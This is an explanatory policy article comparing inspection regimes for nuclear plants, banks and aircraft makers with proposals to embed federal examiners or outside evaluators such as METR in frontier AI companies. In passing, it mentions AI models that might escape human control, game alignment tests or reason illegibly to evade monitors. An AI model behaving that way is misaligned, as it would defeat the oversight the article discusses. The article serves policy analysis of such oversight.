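An earlier federal attempt to make private computing sites report their activity failed in court within weeks. In January 2024, the Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistics agency, ordered 82 cryptocurrency mining companies to report their electricity use every month for six months. These companies run warehouses full of computers that compete to earn new coins by solving mathematical puzzles. The agency had estimated that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity.

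The Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires a federal agency to give the public 60 days to comment and then get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before it sends out a survey like this. The EIA used an emergency procedure to skip the comment period. It argued that a rise of about 50% in the price of bitcoin over three months would encourage more mining, which could strain the grid during cold weather.

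Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued on 22 February. A federal judge in Texas halted the survey the next day, finding that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing there had been no real emergency. The EIA settled on 1 March, agreeing to destroy the answers it had already received and to start again with a proper comment period.

The obstacle was procedural, and the EIA could have sent the same questions to the same companies if it had waited a few months. The miners' computers were as private as any AI company's, and the miners complained that the survey would expose confidential information, but the judge did not hold that the government had no right to ask about private machines.

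The Commerce Department was more careful with its AI proposal later that year. It asked for public comments and planned to collect the reports under an approval it already had for surveys of defence-related industries. The Paperwork Reduction Act covers only requests to ten or more people or companies, but the government's regulations presume that a survey of a whole industry meets that number. A regulator may therefore be unable to avoid the Act, even though there may be fewer than ten frontier developers in the country.

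In 2026 the EIA began pilot surveys of datacentres' energy use in Texas, Washington state and northern Virginia, and Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley urged it to make annual reporting compulsory. Annual figures would arrive long after most training runs had finished.

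## How does the government monitor other private facilities, and would that work for AI?

A reporting law relies on each company to describe its own activity. At nuclear power plants, large banks and aircraft factories, US officials also inspect in person. Private companies own most of these sites, and federal staff have worked full time at some of them for decades, so private ownership alone doesn't prevent government inspection. But inspectors in all three industries have missed serious problems they could have found, and they have advantages that AI inspectors would mostly lack.

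### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor in the United States, and the Atomic Energy Act allows it to inspect whatever it licenses. Since the late 1970s it has stationed resident inspectors at the plants, normally at least two per site. The owner must give them rent-free office space and let them go wherever regular employees can. Staff may not tell others at the plant that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

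Resident inspectors spend their days in the control room and out in the plant, watching tests and reading the log in which workers record faults. They don't operate any equipment. If they find a problem, the NRC can fine the owner or order it to shut down the reactor. The NRC normally reassigns inspectors within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

The NRC publishes its inspection reports but leaves out trade secrets and security details. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year. The Act covers the whole federal government, so it would apply to AI inspectors too.

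Inspectors based at a plant can still miss a serious problem, as they did at Davis-Besse, near Toledo, Ohio. In March 2002, workers there discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten about six inches into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick to hold in the cooling water. The resident inspectors had known of several warning signs, such as filters that kept clogging with rust, but had not realised what they meant. NRC staff had also drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001 so that its owner could check for cracks, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002.

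### Examiners inside large banks

A national bank cannot operate without a charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Federal law lets the OCC's examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work year-round, reading loan files, board minutes, internal audits and the banks' own risk models. The OCC rates each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in critical condition).

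Examiners' ratings of banks are confidential, and a bank may not publish even its own. A bank that shows an examiner its lawyers' advice keeps the right to withhold that advice from everyone else. AI companies would probably want the same protection before letting inspectors see their files.

In 2012, the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase. That spring, traders in the bank's London office lost heavily on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers default, and the losses eventually reached at least $6.2 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important figures about the traders' unit out of its regular reports to the OCC. Other reports showed the unit breaking its risk limits, but the examiners did not follow up. They began asking hard questions only after newspapers wrote about one of the traders, nicknamed the London Whale.

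### FAA inspectors at factories and airlines

A company that mass-produces airliners needs a production certificate from the FAA. In return, it must let the agency inspect its factory, technical data and finished aircraft, and visit its suppliers. Airlines accept similar terms, and an FAA inspector may ride in the cockpit on a passenger flight. The FAA cannot check every part itself, so it relies heavily on manufacturers' own inspectors and authorises some Boeing employees to act on its behalf. It can also promise to keep confidential any safety information that companies volunteer.

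On 5 January 2024, a panel the size of a door blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Everyone on board survived. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to repair rivets, then closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. They had made no record of opening it, so an inspector who checked only the paperwork would have found nothing wrong.

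The NTSB put most of the blame on Boeing but also criticised the FAA's oversight. Michael Whitaker, who then ran the FAA, told the Senate that the agency had been "too hands off" and had focused too much on auditing paperwork. But the FAA did have a strong sanction available. After the accident, it capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 a month, and it did not raise the cap until October 2025.

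### Which of these conditions does AI meet?

Companies in all three industries need the government's permission to operate and can lose it. The inspectors know what they are trying to prevent, have training in the field, and must keep companies' secrets. The Trade Secrets Act already meets the last of these conditions for AI, at least on paper.

AI developers need no federal licence. The closest proposal in Congress to a licensing requirement is a draft by Senate negotiators that would let the government block unsafe models, would impose a duty of care on AI companies and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

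The hazard from AI is also poorly defined. A bank examiner can at least compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

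AI companies' own safety rules contain little that an examiner could hold a company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%, which is low even if some of the criteria suit nuclear reactors better than AI models.

Defining the hazard matters less if the government only wants to monitor training runs, because an inspector can count the chips and the FLOP without knowing how dangerous the model will be. The government would need a definition to act on the count.

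Trained staff would be hard to find, though the number needed might be small. With two inspectors per site, as at nuclear plants, the 20 largest datacentres would need 40. If ten AI developers each had as many examiners as JPMorgan had in 2012, the total would be 650. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) describes people who can test frontier models properly as the scarcest resource, and says most of them work for private companies. The skills needed to read chip logs are less rare.

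### The 2026 proposals

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, follows the nuclear and banking models most closely. As a first step, federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a common hazard scale within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own required safeguards. It is modelled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels.

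Federal examiners would then work inside the companies developing the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and review safeguards "as models are built". As a precedent, the proposal cites the Pentagon, which already stations staff in weapons factories rather than waiting for a weapon to misfire. The examiners would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. Contractors that knowingly hid serious risks in military AI could face penalties, but the proposal does not mention a licence. Examiners who found weak safeguards at a company with no military work might therefore have less power over it than the FAA has over Boeing.

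Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has a similar plan. ARI (2026) proposes binding federal standards, with government examiners to check that developers meet them. Private verifiers would help only later, once there was a market for them that could resist capture by the companies. In ARI's example, a fictional developer called Unicorn must notify the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally. By then, the examiners who work alongside Unicorn's staff have known about the model for months. A separate team of specialists from a national laboratory, who test every developer for the same kind of danger, then comes in.

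Industry leaders have favoured a less intrusive body. On 14 July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers pay for and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Under his plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

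The Council's article, by three experts, argues that a body of this kind could work, but that its design matters more than its legal form. It would let AI companies fund shared testing equipment but not the writing of safety standards. It also warns that a body without guaranteed access can evaluate only what a company lets it see. Like Amodei's FAA proposal, the plan would test finished models, so on its own it would reveal little about training in progress.

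In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) suggests a new federal agency whose five members could investigate, demand regular reports, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders. He describes the paper's 16 notes as tentative and leaves open whether the commission should license AI companies. He would prefer it to be independent of the president but doubts that the Constitution, as the Supreme Court now reads it, allows that. A president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause, but nobody could enforce the promise.

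The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, proposes a far more radical approach called Plan A. The United States and China would agree to regulate frontier AI jointly, relying on "total research transparency". Almost anything a researcher at one company could see, such as training code or a model's design, would be open to everyone, and outsiders could run the same experiments. The finished models would stay locked away, even from the researchers, and customers' data would remain private.

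Under Plan A, an inspector would not need to guess which facts will matter. Rivals' researchers, who understand the work best and have a strong incentive to report violations, could read the code and point them out. But companies would have to give up most of their trade secrets, which are worth enormous sums, and that might well count as a taking of their property. NRC inspectors, by contrast, keep a plant's secrets confidential.

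| Proposal | Who would look | When | Would officials learn of a run before it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded examiners | Federal staff inside the company | While it builds a model | Yes, at the companies covered |
| FINRA-style body | Testers paid for by the industry | Up to 30 days before release | Probably not |
| AI Regulatory Commission | The commission's staff | When reports fall due, or during an investigation | If its rules required notice |
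| Plan A | Almost anyone, including rivals and China | All the time | Yes |

Embedded examiners could read a developer's records of its computing jobs, and from these they could tell whether the chips were training a model far more easily than from a power meter. But the government must first know which companies to send examiners to. This is harder for AI than for nuclear power plants or big banks, which nobody can run in secret, because a few thousand chips fit in an ordinary building.

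### What companies have let outsiders see

Some AI companies have already voluntarily given outsiders access. In February and March 2026, METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI systems, ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents used inside these companies might start operating outside the companies' control. Apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

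The larger restriction was on what METR could ask. It had to show in advance how each question was relevant to the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes, whereas a resident inspector at a nuclear plant can open a cabinet without first explaining what might be in it. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but not for a full account of how the company trained it. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss them.

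Seeing a company's private documents can still change an outsider's view. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do so much harm, but they did not think its evidence was enough to confidently rule out misalignment. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

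Access improved that month, when six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

Anthropic can still remove confidential facts. The team's first study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep back information that could help other AI developers. METR disclosed the existence of the redactions and described the ones that mattered. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated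 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So METR can disagree with Anthropic in public, though readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

Amodei has compared evaluators like these to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. The point about authority seems right, since JPMorgan could not have made the OCC's examiners leave. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, is more hopeful but warns that such evaluations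 may achieve little if the findings don't affect companies' decisions.

In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate to require independent audits. They welcomed the companies' promises but pointed out that when transparency is voluntary, each company decides how much to reveal.

### Objections to putting officials inside AI companies

Officials might use their access to punish a company the government dislikes. In early 2026, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Senator Elizabeth Warren alleged that this was retaliation. In August, Senator Mark Warner and colleagues complained that federal oversight of new models was unpredictable and its standards opaque (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*,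 2026). In November, PBS News reported that staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*AP sources*, 2026).

Congress could reduce this danger by setting in law what examiners may look at and letting companies challenge penalties in court, as Sunstein suggests. Neither measure would fully replace an independent agency. The objection is most serious when the same officials can read everything and also withhold a licence. It is much weaker against a rule that gives officials only the size, place and dates of each training run, because they could do little with those facts against a company.

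Large firms might also shape the rules to suit themselves. The White House completed its voluntary framework for testing models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that had read it were large, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Publishing the rules would fix this unequal access, and a high compute threshold would spare small firms the cost of inspections.

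Industry funding is a subtler problem, which the Council on Foreign Relations compares to banks paying agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects most of its budget from the companies it licenses, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency funds itself through charges to banks. Those companies cannot switch to another regulator's inspectors for their next inspection, whereas issuers could shop around for a rating. If AI companies had to pay a fee and had no say over who inspected them, industry funding would be less of a concern.

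Leaks are a danger even where confidentiality rules are strict. In April 2025, the OCC told Congress that intruders had broken into its email and read highly sensitive information about banks' finances. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly cut back on the data they sent the OCC electronically. A body with access to every frontier developer's unreleased models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, as the Council's experts warn. Examiners could lower the risk by reading sensitive files on the company's machines and taking away only their conclusions.

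The last objection is that oversight would make the United States lose its lead over China. Notifying the government of each training run would hardly slow companies down, because it would take so little staff time. Examiners who also checked a company's defences against theft might help protect the lead, because stealing a model is much quicker than training one. Waiting for an examiner's approval before each run would slow companies more, particularly if approval took weeks. Plan A would deliberately give up much of the American lead so that the United States could see China's research and have a say over its development. A purely domestic law would achieve neither, so it offers American companies little reason to accept the same openness.
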